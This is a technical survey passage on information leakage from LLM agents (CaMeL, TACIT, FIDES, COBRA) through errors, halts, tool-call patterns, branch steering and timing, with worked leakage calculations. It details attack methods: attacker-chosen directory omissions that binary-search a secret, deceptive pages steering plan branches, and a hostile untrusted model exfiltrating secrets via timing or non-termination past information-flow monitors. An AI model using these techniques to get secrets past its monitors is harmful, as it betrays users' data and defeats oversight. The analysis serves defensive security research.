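In a more striking example from Alvim and colleagues, a database holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program reveals one randomly chosen user's password. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, which is 10 bits of leakage but has no practical importance. For an attacker who wants any one user's password, the chance rises from 2^−10 to certainty, which is also 10 bits of leakage but is a serious breach.

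Differences can also mislead. Raising an attacker's chance of success from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is a far bigger change than raising it from 0.4 to 0.7, but both add 0.3. In bits, the first rise is about 18 and the second is 0.81. It seems sensible to report both the ratio and the difference when the numbers are available. Additive leakage is harder to calculate because it has no general formula as simple as the sum of column maxima. Alvim and colleagues show that finding the largest additive leakage over all priors is NP-complete for an attacker who wants the exact secret, so no known method stays fast as the table grows.

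### One unlucky run

The search for locker repairs has a min-capacity of 1 bit, but a user whose code is 7 loses all 4 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns an average over everything the attacker might have seen. That average helps someone decide whether to deploy an agent, but it is less helpful to a monitor that must decide whether to let a single run continue.

Judging a system by its worst outcome would be too harsh. Smith finds that a measure that does this rates a password checker as badly as a program that prints the password, because one lucky guess reveals the whole password.

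The alternative is to measure how much leaked in the run that happened, which researchers call dynamic leakage. The obvious method is to subtract the attacker's uncertainty after the observation from the uncertainty before it. This works well for the locker codes, which are equally likely. A run with the repair search leaks 4 bits, and a run without it leaks 0.09 bits. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is the Shannon leakage of 0.34 bits.

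With an uneven prior, the subtraction can give absurd results. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) give an example in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, with three possible secrets that have probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. A program reveals only whether the secret is the likely one, and on this run it isn't. Before the run, the attacker was fairly confident, with 0.67 bits of entropy. Now two equally likely secrets remain, so the entropy is 1 bit. The subtraction gives −0.33 bits, as if the attacker had lost information by ruling out the likely secret.

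Soares and colleagues explain the error with two partners, Bob and Alice, who share a goal. Bob has seen nothing, and Alice has seen the outcome of the run. The old method judges Bob's beliefs by Bob's own probabilities, which the run has shown to be badly off. Their new measure judges both partners by what Alice now knows, and counts the leakage as the advantage of acting on her beliefs rather than Bob's. For Shannon's measure, the calculation is:

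```
per-run leakage = sum over x of  p(x | y) · log2( p(x | y) / π(x) )
```

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the example, both remaining secrets went from 1/16 to 1/2, an eightfold increase, so the run leaked 3 bits. A run that confirmed the favourite would have leaked 0.19 bits. The old and new methods give the same average over all runs, 0.54 bits, so people who looked only at averages did not notice the fault.

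Clarkson, Myers and Schneider proposed a related idea earlier, in *Belief in Information Flow*. They argued that measuring uncertainty is inadequate when an attacker's assumptions may be wrong, and measured the accuracy of the attacker's beliefs instead. Their method requires the analyst to specify the true secret, whereas the 2025 measure needs only the observed outcome, so a monitor could use it without knowing the secret.

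Results for single runs can still look odd to someone who does know the secret. In another example from Soares and colleagues, a company answers questions about whether its health records contain a case of a disease, and protects people by giving the wrong answer a third of the time. It then adds a second step that changes half of the yes answers to no. On average, the extra step can only help privacy. But suppose the true answer is no, the first step changes it to yes, and the second changes it back. An attacker who sees the final answer guesses correctly, whereas the intermediate answer would have led them to guess wrong.

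### Passwords, diagnoses and documents

Min-entropy leakage is the natural measure for a password on a site that locks the account after a few failed attempts. It is based on a single guess, but three guesses succeed at most three times as often as one, so if the chance of success with one guess is tiny, the chance with three is still small. If people pick their own passwords and nobody knows how predictable they are, min-capacity gives an upper limit on the factor by which a leak can multiply the attacker's chance of success. It doesn't measure the attacker's chance before the leak, and a popular password is easy to guess even then. Shannon leakage comes closer to describing an attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can test as many guesses as they like.

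A diagnosis is different because the most likely answer is often "healthy", and evidence can greatly change the probability of illness without changing the best guess. Suppose one person in twenty has a condition, and an agent looks up a specialist in 80% of runs for people who have it and 5% of runs for people who don't. Seeing the lookup raises the probability of the condition from 5% to 46%. "Healthy" is still the better guess, so an attacker who observes the agent is right 95% of the time, the same as without observing it, and the min-entropy leakage is zero.

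Anyone in that position would feel that something had leaked. The per-run measure gives 1.02 bits for a run with the lookup, while the Shannon average over all runs is only 0.12 bits. A gain function can express the harm more directly. For example, an insurer might gain ten times as much from turning away a person with the condition as from accepting one without it. Before the observation, its best policy is to accept everyone. Afterwards it can turn away the people whose agents made the lookup, which raises its expected gain by 37%, or 0.46 bits. The channel's min-capacity is 0.81 bits, so an analyst could have used it to detect the leak without ever having thought of the insurer.

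It also matters whose knowledge the measure uses. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a doctor is 90% sure that a patient has one disease, but a test with a 1% error rate comes back negative. The doctor sensibly switches to one of two other diseases, and the per-run measure records a gain. If the result was a false negative, anyone who knew the truth would see that the test had made the doctor's guess worse. An outsider who infers a person's illness from an agent's requests can be misled in the same way, and a confident wrong inference may still harm that person.

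With a large document, an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the whole text before the leak, and usually almost none afterwards. Comparing two such tiny probabilities has the same weakness as it did for the database of 1,000 passwords. The attacker probably wants something specific, such as the price in a contract, so the analyst should write a gain function for the price and report additive leakage alongside the ratio. If the concern is wholesale copying, Shannon leakage measures how much text gets out on average, but that average can be modest even if the whole text occasionally leaks, as with Smith's Program A.

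If an outsider can distinguish at most 100 patterns of behaviour in one run, the min-capacity is at most log2 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is far too little to carry a page of text, but a single bit is enough to reveal whether a merger is going ahead.

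## Leaks through errors, refusals and halts

A plan can give away a secret by failing. Suppose the user wants to know where the locker is and when the building closes, and the attacker's website publishes a directory with the location of each locker. The planner model writes:

```
code      = read_locker_code()
directory = fetch_page("locker directory")
place     = directory[code]
hours     = fetch_page("opening hours")
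show_user(place, hours)
```

The plan has no branches, and neither request contains any part of the code. But locker 7 has a faulty door, so the directory omits it. If the code is 7, the third line tries to look up an entry that does not exist. This raises an exception, and the interpreter abandons the plan before requesting the opening hours. The attacker expected two requests and sees one, so the code must be 7. If the second request arrives, the code is one of the other fifteen. The directory request also shows the attacker that a run has started. Without it, seeing no requests could just mean that nobody was using the agent.

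CaMeL's strict mode is meant for cases like this, but ordinary checks on each call's arguments would pass both runs.

### One bit per run

Tallam and Miller say such an exception leaks one bit per execution, which is correct as an upper limit for this plan. The attacker sees one of two outcomes, as with the search for locker repairs, so the plan leaks 1 bit of min-entropy and 0.34 bits by Shannon's measure.

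But the limit applies to a single run, and the attacker may see many. The attacker also runs the website, and so decides which lockers the directory leaves out. Suppose the same user's agent returns k times, and each time the attacker leaves out a different locker. Either one of the k runs fails and reveals the code, or none of them does. That makes k + 1 possible outcomes, which can leak at most log2(k + 1) bits:

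| Lockers tested, one per run | Attacker's chance of guessing the code | Min-entropy leakage | Shannon leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/16 | 1 bit | 0.34 bits |
| 3 | 4/16 | 2 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 7 | 8/16 | 3 bits | 2.22 bits |
| 15 | 16/16 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

Leaving out half the directory is much faster. In the first run, the attacker omits every locker from 8 up. If that run fails, the next directory omits every locker from 12 up. If it succeeds, the next one omits every locker from 4 up. Each run halves the number of possible codes, so four runs are enough to identify the code. For a 32-bit secret, this method takes 32 runs instead of about four billion. A limit of one bit per execution therefore offers little protection unless something also limits the number of executions.

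### When the defence reacts

A refusal can leak information in the same way as an error. If the decision to block a call depends on the locker code, or on a label that the code has influenced, anyone who notices the missing call learns something about the code. A policy that blocks every call of a certain kind reveals nothing about it.

Approval requests can also leak information, though less obviously. Suppose a policy requires the user's approval before any web request when the locker is one of the four beside the clinic. The website can't see the dialog on the user's screen, but an expected request will arrive late if the user agrees and never arrive if the user declines. An administrator who receives the approval requests would learn directly that the locker is one of those four. Fu and colleagues point out that even the rule for when an agent asks can be worth hiding, because an attacker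 could learn from it which agents will act without asking.

The text of an error message can reveal more than the fact that an error occurred. In Python, looking up a missing entry in the directory produces the message `KeyError: 7`, which contains the whole code. An agent that passes this message back to its planner model gives the code to the company that runs the model.

CaMeL sends errors back to the planner model, which needs them to write a better plan, but it censors them first. Garby and colleagues object that this censorship has no formal guarantee. They also point out that the loop that retries failed plans is ordinary Python outside the interpreter, so it does not track labels. Each attempt starts with a clean record, even though the new plan depends on how the old one failed. Even a message reporting only that the plan failed can leak one bit. They argue that one such bit would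 be unremarkable, but that the loop lets a program repeat the test until it has recovered the entire secret.

CaMeL's planner model is unlikely to attempt this because it never reads untrusted text, so probably at most a few bits will leak. Retrying can still make the failure more visible. If the new plan repeats the requests made before the error, the website receives the request for the directory twice.

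Garby and colleagues' banking agent, Randori, avoids this problem by having its planner model first test its plan on invented data, where the model can safely read every error in full. The agent runs the plan on real data only once it works in testing. A live run can still fail, because LLMbda cannot catch many kinds of runtime error and the tests do not reveal violations of the label rules.

TACIT has an advantage here because its compiler rejects forbidden code before the code has read anything. The rejection can't depend on the secret's value, so the agent can see the full error message and try again. Errors that arise once the code is running can depend on that value.

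### How a monitor can create a leak

CaMeL misses the trick with `flag` and `near` because it raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) describes a runtime rule that closes this gap without analysing the paths the program does not take. The rule is called "no sensitive upgrade", and it has the monitor halt a program before it changes a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret.

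With code 13, the monitor halts the trick at `flag = False`, before the search. With code 5, the program never reaches that assignment, and no search takes place either. The search therefore no longer reveals the code, but the halt might. A monitor that watches a single run can't halt at an assignment that the run skips, so it halts only for codes from 12 up. The rest of the plan then runs only for codes below 12.

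The rule can even make a harmless plan leak:

```
near = False
if code >= 12: near = True
near = False
fetch_page("opening hours")
```

Without a monitor, this plan makes the same request for every code, so the request reveals nothing. With the monitor, codes 12 to 15 halt the plan on the second line, and the request never arrives. The website can now tell whether the code is at least 12, which leaks 1 bit, or 0.81 bits by Shannon's measure.

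Austin and Flanagan's *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* uses a program of this shape to show that the rule is too strict. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues similarly object that the check stops a program even if the program never uses the variable again.

Austin and Flanagan's alternative allows the assignment and marks the variable as "partially leaked". The monitor halts only if the program later does something sensitive with the variable, such as branching on it. In the plan above, the third line overwrites `near`, so the plan finishes for every code. Austin and Flanagan prove that any run that finishes under the older rule also finishes under the new one.

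A programmer can remove many of the remaining halts by marking the variable as secret on both paths before the program uses it. Austin and Flanagan suggest finding where these marks belong automatically, by running an application for a while without enforcing the rules. That makes sense for a web application with thousands of users, but it is less promising for an agent whose planner model writes a new plan for each request, because a plan may run only once.

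### More than one bit in a single run

Even a single run can leak more than one bit if the attacker sees where it stopped. In this plan, `stop()` stands for anything that ends the run, such as an error, a crash or an endless loop:

```
code = read_locker_code()
for i in range(15):
    if code == i: stop()
    fetch_page(notices[i])
```

The number of requests equals the code. The plan stops before its first request if the code is 0, fetches five notices if it is 5, and fetches all fifteen if it is 15. An attacker who knows that the plan ran therefore recovers all 4 bits.

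Askarov, Hunt and colleagues analysed programs like this in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008). Well-known information-flow tools, including Jif for Java and the SPARK Examiner for Ada, accept these programs because the loop's length and outputs are public and the branch that depends on the secret produces no output. Researchers had often justified these tools by arguing that a program could leak at most one bit by failing to finish. The designer of JFlow, an ancestor of Jif, made this argument in 1999 about programs that run out of memory.

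The argument works for a program that produces a single result at the end. The usual definition of termination-insensitive noninterference covers this case, because it compares only the final states of runs that finish. If a program prints its secret and then loops forever, no run finishes, so the program counts as secure under this definition.

Askarov and colleagues replaced this definition with one that follows the attacker's knowledge as the run proceeds. Let K(o1 … on) be the set of secrets that could have produced the outputs seen so far. When another output o appears, the program must satisfy:

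```
K(o1 … on, o) = union of K(o1 … on, o') over every possible next output o'
```

The attacker may learn something from seeing that the program produced another output, but nothing more from the output's contents. In a deterministic program, the public inputs therefore fix a single list of outputs, and the secret affects only how far down the list the program gets.

An attacker who watches for at most t outputs can therefore distinguish at most t + 1 cases. If the secret has N bits and every value is equally likely:

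```
chance of guessing the secret  ≤  (t + 1) / 2^N
min-entropy leakage            ≤  log2(t + 1)
```

The same formula applies to k runs with a different locker missing each time, because in both cases the attacker learns only where the failure occurred, if there was one. With fifteen requests, the notice plan leaks log2 16 = 4 bits, which is the limit.

To be certain of learning an entire N-bit secret, the attacker needs at least 2^N − 1 outputs, so each extra bit doubles the work. Askarov and colleagues timed the attack with a program that wrote its outputs to shared memory while a second process checked whether they had stopped changing. On a 3 GHz processor, they extracted a 32-bit number in under 6 seconds. They estimated that a credit card number with 15 significant digits would take about 18.5 days, and considered a 128-bit encryption key infeasible to extract.

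An agent that makes web requests is far slower. At one request per second, leaking a 32-bit secret would take up to 136 years, but leaking a four-digit PIN would take less than three hours. The bound is reassuring for encryption keys but much less so for the small secrets agents often handle. If some values are more likely than others, watching t outputs helps an attacker as much as up to t + 1 guesses would, and a program can test the most common PINs first.

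The bound also covers only one run of a deterministic program. An attacker who can restart the program after each halt can halve the remaining possibilities with each run, and so learn a 32-bit secret in 32 runs.

The theorem for LLMbda has the older form, so it does not limit what someone watching the requests could learn from a run that never finishes. But LLMbda checks labels at every step, so it probably protects secrets better than the theorem guarantees.

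### Turning errors into data

Odersky and colleagues consider banning exceptions an impractical remedy because ordinary events, such as a division by zero or a lack of memory, can cause them. In TACIT, the agent's functions instead return a `Try`, a standard Scala value that holds either a result or an error. Code can wrap an error in `Classified` like any other secret. In the directory plan, `place` would become a wrapped value containing either a location or a failure, and the plan would request the opening hours in both cases.

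This handles the missing directory entry well. But Scala's `Try` does not catch errors that the language treats as fatal, such as running out of memory or stack space, so the system has to contain those elsewhere. An endless loop raises no error. A time limit can interrupt it, but the system then has to hide the timeout too.

TACIT's guarantee excludes timing and termination. Its designers mention that an agent could leak a single bit by making a computation on classified data take longer for some values than for others. As with exceptions, a hostile model can repeat the leak by submitting one piece of code after another. If the model can tell which pieces hang, it could learn the locker code from four pieces, each of which loops forever if the locker code is above a chosen threshold, even though the model would see only asterisks.

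Tallam and Miller propose a similar change for CaMeL, in which tools return a structured result marked as a success or an error. This turns a hidden jump into ordinary data. If a plan tests whether the lookup succeeded and then makes a request, a system that tracks branches can detect that the request depends on the code. This works only if the success mark carries the same label as the secret; otherwise, the plan leaks the same bit as before. The change also fails if a tool crashes without returning anything.

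Tallam and Miller also propose taking the same steps, with the same timing, whether an operation succeeds or fails. In the directory plan, this would remove the signal because the website would always receive both requests. But it would also make the agent less useful. The agent could look elsewhere for a missing locker only if it did so every time, and some tasks require different steps, such as sending a message only if a lookup succeeds. A plan also cannot continue normally if the interpreter has crashed or the machine has run out of memory. Tallam and Miller did not measure how much either proposal reduces leakage.

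An easier fix for this particular plan is to request the opening hours before looking up the locker, so that an error in the lookup can't stop the request. This works whenever the agent can make the public requests without the secret and doesn't restart a failed plan from the beginning.

Removing the termination leak is harder. Askarov and colleagues explain that it requires either a difficult proof that the program always keeps making progress or severe restrictions, such as a ban on loops that depend on secrets. In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov describe the usual compromise, which is to apply a strict guarantee to untrusted code and a weaker one to code that is unlikely to exploit the leak aggressively. By that standard, the leak is probably more acceptable in CaMeL than in TACIT, where the model that writes the code is untrusted.

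## Leaks through which tools are called and how often

A plan that never fails can still leak a secret through the calls it makes. An agent's access pattern is the record of the order and number of its requests and the destination and size of each, without their secret contents.

Few observers see the whole pattern of an agent's tool calls. Someone running a web server sees only the requests that server receives, and someone watching the network can't tell which page the agent asked for, but whoever runs a gateway that relays all of the agent's calls sees the whole pattern. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) adds anyone who can read the agent's own log, which records every call, and other customers who share a cache with the agent, who may be able to tell what it has looked up.

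### One request for each unit of the code

Tallam and Miller warn about loops like this one:

```
code = read_locker_code()
for i in range(code): fetch_page("notices")
```

The requests are identical and contain nothing secret, so a check on their arguments allows them all. But as with the plan that stopped partway through the notices, the number of requests equals the code, so all 4 bits leak.

Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops. With a cap of three, codes 0, 1 and 2 still produce distinct counts, while the other thirteen codes produce three requests each. Four outcomes give 2 bits of min-entropy leakage, and the Shannon leakage is 3/16 · 4 + 13/16 · log2(16/13) = 0.99 bits. Codes 0, 1 and 2 still leak all 4 bits, and the plan no longer works for codes above 3. Refusing to run the loop for codes above 3 leaks just as much, because they then look the same as code 0.

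They also suggest combining the requests into one batch, which helps only if the batch size doesn't depend on the code. The plan could always request 15 copies and discard any that aren't needed, but it would have to do this even when the code is 0 and none are needed. A compromise that wastes fewer requests is to round the number up to either 7 or 15.

| How the plan fetches the page | Outcomes | Min-entropy leakage | Shannon leakage | Average copies fetched |
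|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per unit of the code | 16 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 7.5 |
| Once per unit, up to three | 4 | 2 bits | 0.99 bits | 2.6 |
| Rounded up to 7 or 15 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 11 |
| Batch of fifteen, except for code 0 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.34 bits | 14.1 |
| Batch of fifteen for every code | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 15 |

Complete protection requires twice as many copies as the original loop. That is manageable for a locker code, but a four-digit PIN would need a batch of 9,999.

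The order of tool calls can also leak information. If a plan always fetches the same three pages but the code determines their order, the six possible orders can leak up to log2 6 = 2.58 bits. Fetching the pages in a fixed order removes this leak, usually with no downside.

Tallam and Miller recommend a strict mode for secret-dependent loops that would block state-changing calls or ask the user to confirm them. Read literally, this rule would allow their own example, because fetching a page changes nothing that belongs to the user. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a read-only call can still be visible to an outsider. A strict mode meant to stop leaks therefore has to cover every call that an outsider can see.

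### Tasks that cannot avoid a leak

Padding works for page requests because an unnecessary request does little harm, but an unnecessary payment or email can be harmful. For some tasks, no planner can both succeed every time and keep its calls independent of the secret.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response solve it whatever the agent's data sources contain, and data-dependent otherwise. One of their examples of a data-dependent task is to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The agent fails if it creates the event without a request or ignores a request.

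This idea leads to a lower bound on leakage. For each secret x, let S(x) be the set of call sequences that solve the task, described as the attacker would see them. Suppose there are m secrets, x1 to xm, whose sets have no sequence in common. A planner that always succeeds must choose a sequence from S(x1) when the secret is x1, and so on. Each row of its channel therefore puts all its probability, which adds up to 1, in a different group of columns:

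```
sum over y of  (largest C(x, y))
      ≥ sum over i of  sum over y in S(xi) of  C(xi, y)
      = 1 + 1 + … + 1  =  m

min-capacity ≥ log2 m
```

The bound holds for any planner, including one that chooses at random. For the calendar task, m is 2, so at least 1 bit leaks to anyone who can see whether the agent created an event. FIDES can keep the leak to 1 bit if the quarantined model's yes-or-no answer is the only information about the emails that affects which calls follow. The calendar's provider learns more because it also sees the date and the guests.

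The plan that looked up one hall's opening hours is not in this position, because fetching both pages works for every code.

In a data-dependent task, every pair of secrets may still have a solution in common. Suppose each of three possible allergies rules out a different one of three restaurants, and the agent has to book one of the other two. No restaurant is safe for all three allergies, but any two allergies have a safe restaurant in common. An agent that picks at random between the two safe restaurants has a min-capacity of log2 1.5, or 0.58 bits, whereas one that follows a fixed rule leaks at least 1 bit. Costa and colleagues' definition also counts the final response to the user, which an outsider may never see. Data dependence therefore indicates a possible leak, but the analyst still has to work out m for a particular attacker. Program-analysis tools can automatically count the visible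 sequences of a given plan.

By the same argument, if a strict mode keeps an agent's visible calls from revealing anything, the agent's success rates for the m secrets add up to at most 1. A calendar agent that always creates an event when someone has asked for a meeting must then also create one when nobody has. If the strict mode forbids the call altogether, the agent fails whenever there is a request. The agent can ask the user to approve the call, but approval is a form of declassification, and the call still reveals whether there was a request.

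How often this matters depends on what the agent does. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 42.9% of the Slack tasks and 43.8% of the banking tasks were data-dependent. One banking task, for example, is to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. These shares are best read as a rough upper limit on the share of tasks that leak secrets, since some of the data may not be secret and some of the calls may go only to parties that already know it. The bank, for instance, learns little from the password change because it already has the transaction records.

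In their tests with no attack under way, turning on FIDES's policies lowered the share of tasks completed from 65% to 52.5% in banking and from 63.8% to 47.6% on Slack, but only from 63.5% to 59% in the office tasks. Those policies guard mainly against injections, so a strict mode for secrets might lower task completion by a different amount.

### What observers have inferred from agents

The bound gives the amount of information that must leak, but an attacker may not be able to use that information. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* with 1,000 invented users and 4,000 agent runs. They asked language models to guess 17 facts about each user, such as citizenship and religion. Their default model got 18.0% right without seeing any calls. This rose to 26.3% with the full record of one run, including the calls' arguments and results, and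 to 32.8% with four runs by the same user linked together.

Given only the tool names, descriptions and order of calls, the model got 14.5% right, which is worse than guessing without them. An ideal attacker can't do worse by seeing more, because it can always ignore the extra information. The result therefore shows that this model made poor use of the pattern, and the pattern may still contain useful information.

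*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that patterns revealed much more when agents researched a question across the web. Such an agent typically visits 70 to 140 domains for one query. A language model tried to reconstruct the user's question from the domain names, message sizes and times. A second model scored the guesses from 0 to 1, and in the main test they averaged 0.77 for matching the user's goal and 0.52 for matching the specific subject. These scores measure similarity rather than the share of questions recovered, and they come from only 20 test questions. Decoy queries and limits on which sites the agent could visit reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average.

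The two results are compatible because a general-purpose tool's name reveals little about a user, while the domain name of a clinic or an immigration lawyer can reveal a lot. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, where the host names didn't indicate a topic, an observer who saw only network traffic identified the sensitive topic 4% of the time, about the same as chance.

Mohammadi and colleagues mainly studied agents that save time by sending requests they may not need. For example, when a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early, the agent also looks up available apartments and loan rates in case the user asks about those next. In a test with fixed plans, a language model that saw the requests as the tool providers would, including their contents, identified the hidden topic 97% of the time, compared with 44% when the agent sent only the requests it needed. Allowing only read-only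 tools made no difference. Changing or withholding a request before it left the agent did help, because nobody can take back a request once it is sent.

Sending requests early is dangerous when the agent's guesses about what to fetch depend on what it knows about the user. An agent that instead always fetches the pages for both halls in advance hides the locker code better than one that waits.

### Encrypted databases

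Researchers have studied access patterns for much longer in encrypted databases, where a company stores its records on someone else's server, encrypted so that the server can't read them. In that field, "access pattern" refers only to the set of encrypted records that the server returns for each query. The number of records returned is called the "communication volume".

In *Generic Attacks on Secure Outsourced Databases* (2016), Kellaris, Kollios and colleagues showed that seeing which encrypted records each query returns, or only how many, can be enough for a server to reconstruct the hidden values. They considered range queries, such as a request for all patients aged 30 to 40. The attack requires no knowledge of the data or the queries, but it assumes that every range is equally likely to be queried.

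Suppose the database holds locker codes from 0 to 15. There are 136 possible ranges. A record with code 0 appears in 16 of them, or 12%, while one with code 7 appears in 72, or 53%. The server can work out how far a record's code is from the nearer end of the scale by counting how often it returns that encrypted record. It can then work out the records' positions relative to one another from how often they appear together. The server can't tell the true database from its mirror image, in which every 0 is a 15 and every 1 is a 14.

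The volume-only attack counts how many queries return each number of records, then solves for a set of values that would produce those counts. It succeeded on all 6,786 databases of patient records that Kellaris and colleagues tried. It also works against oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which records the server accesses, because the amount of data returned still depends on the query.

Both attacks need about N^4 queries, where N is the number of possible values, and Kellaris and colleagues prove that for some databases no attack can succeed with far fewer. The locker codes would take about 65,000 queries, and a value with 365 possibilities would take about 18 billion. Kellaris and colleagues simulated the queries in many of their tests because collecting them would have taken more than an hour.

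An agent working for one person will rarely make 65,000 queries, and its queries won't be uniformly random. An agent that serves a whole company could plausibly make that many, and later attacks don't need the queries to be uniform. *Pump Up the Volume* (2018) presents attacks that use only volume and assume nothing about how the data or the queries are distributed. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) extends this kind of attack to encrypted vector search, a way of finding documents by similarity that many agents rely on.

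### Branch steering

In the leaks described so far, a secret determines which calls the agent makes. Untrusted data can also determine them, even in an agent that isolates its planner model. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in CaMeL, untrusted data can't add a path to the plan but can affect which path the agent takes.

This matters most for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner model can't see the screen, so its plan has to allow for login pages, pop-ups and much else. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. Its plans contained 39.7 branches on average, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. They also identified a weakness they call branch steering, in which a deceptive page can make a condition appear true and so send the agent down a branch meant for another situation,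 without giving it any instruction.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 attacks of this kind, of which 87.8% succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA and 90.5% against an ordinary agent. The first figure probably overstates the danger to a carefully configured CaMeL, because Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies. Zingrillo and colleagues' defence, COBRA, decides before the run which sites, operations and argument values each branch may use, then checks outgoing requests against that list. It stopped every attack in their benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks.

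These defences constrain different things, and each leaves something open:

| Defence | What it constrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL-NOVA | The actions that can appear in a run | Which planned branch a deceptive page selects |
| COBRA | The sites, operations and arguments allowed in each branch | Whether the branch's condition is true, and how many permitted requests the agent makes |
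| Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension of CaMeL | The text that passes between agents as instructions | Which planned branch untrusted data selects |
| Mohammadi and colleagues' contracts | Requests sent before the agent knows it needs them | The pattern of requests that it does need |

Branch steering is a problem of integrity, because the harm is a wrong action, and it can occur even when the agent holds no secrets. A leak through the access pattern is a problem of confidentiality and can occur without any interference from the attacker, so solving one problem doesn't solve the other. For example, COBRA could permit the plan that fetches one hall's opening hours, since each page is legitimate in its own branch, and it sets no limit on the loop that fetches the notices.

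### When the attacker chooses the question

The two problems can combine. Suppose the plan takes the boundary between the halls from a guide on the attacker's website:

```
guide = fetch_page("locker guide")
limit = ask_quarantined("last locker in east hall", guide, Number)
if code <= limit: fetch_page("east hall hours")
else:             fetch_page("west hall hours")
```

If the guide always gives the correct limit, 7, the attacker learns one bit, which hall the locker is in, and running the plan a hundred times reveals nothing more. But if the attacker changes the limit between runs, each run can reveal another bit, and four runs can reveal the whole code, as they did with the incomplete locker directory.

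Each run has a min-capacity of at most 1 bit, so a report of leakage per run would look the same in both cases. An analyst should treat the attacker's input as a choice between channels, calculate the leakage for the worst choice, and then consider how leakage accumulates when the attacker can choose again.

Labels can help if they cover branches as well as data. The condition `code <= limit` depends on both secret and untrusted data. A policy could forbid visible calls that depend on such a condition but allow them when trusted sources alone determined what the condition tests, much as Costa and colleagues' release policy does for data. Security researchers call this robust declassification. If the user supplied `limit`, the plan would still leak one bit, but the attacker could not choose which one. COBRA applies a similar rule to permissions. It asks the user before committing to a plan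 when the user's permission for an action depends on a condition that only untrusted data could establish.

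## Leaks through timing

An agent that makes the same requests in the same order for every locker code can still reveal the code by when it makes them. In this plan, `tidy_up()` stands for a private computation that takes 100 milliseconds and calls no tools:

```
code = read_locker_code()
fetch_page("notices")
for i in range(code): tidy_up()
fetch_page("opening hours")
```

Both requests are outside the loop and contain nothing secret, so a check that covers branches as well as data should still allow them. But the second request reaches the website 0 to 1.5 seconds later than it would for code 0, and dividing that delay by 100 milliseconds gives the code.

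### Where delays come from

Loops and branches in the plan are the easiest sources of delay to find, because anyone reading the plan can see which steps depend on the secret.

A call to a language model can take longer for some private data than for other data, even if the plan has no branches. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so longer answers take more time. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues that used the total response time to infer, for example, which language a model was translating into. Limiting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer removes most of the variation in the answer's length, but a model that reasons before answering may still take longer over some emails than others. Providers also save time by reusing work on prompts their servers have recently processed. Another customer on the same server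 can test a guess at someone's prompt by sending it and checking whether the answer comes back unusually fast.

Shared hardware causes delays too. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. When two programs take turns on a processor, each pushes some of the other's data out of the cache, which slows the other program down. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) lists several other parts of a processor that can leak in this way, including branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next. An attacker on the same machine can measure these delays without seeing any of the agent's requests.

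### What removing the clock achieves

*The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) uses a definition in which a timing channel exists when the receiver has two clocks and the sender controls their relative speeds. A program can always use its own progress as one clock. CaMeL's interpreter doesn't provide a second, so code in a plan can't determine whether a tool call took a millisecond or a minute, unless a tool's result includes the current time.

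This doesn't affect the website, which has its own clock. Tallam and Miller suggest removing precise timers from untrusted code or making them less accurate, but this has the same limitation. They also suggest padding sensitive operations to their longest running time and making tool calls on a fixed schedule, which would affect the timing the website can measure. They did not test any of these measures.

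### How much one delay can carry

Odersky and colleagues mention that TACIT could leak a "single bit" through timing. That is correct for code that is either fast or slow, but code can have more than two possible running times. An untrusted model could submit a pure function that does useless arithmetic for 100 milliseconds times the locker code. The result would print as asterisks, but the company hosting the model could measure how long it took to arrive. If the company can reliably distinguish the sixteen durations, one call leaks all 4 bits of the code.

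One call can leak up to log₂(N) bits, where N is the number of durations the attacker can tell apart. At 4 bits per call, leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take 32 calls and an average of 24 seconds of deliberate delay in total. Leaking the same key by halting a single run is infeasible.

Noise reduces the leakage. Suppose each call also has a random delay that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to W milliseconds. If W is more than 100, the ranges for neighbouring codes overlap and the attacker can confuse them. The possible times then cover 1,500 + W milliseconds, and the highest probability density at each point is 1/W. Adding up these maxima, as in the formula for min-capacity, gives:

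```
min-entropy leakage = log2( (1500 + W) / W )     if W is at least 100
```

| Largest random delay (W) | Average random delay | Attacker's chance of guessing the code | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 100% | 4 bits |
| 0.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 30% | 2.25 bits |
| 1.6 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 12% | 0.95 bits |
| 15 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 7% | 0.14 bits |

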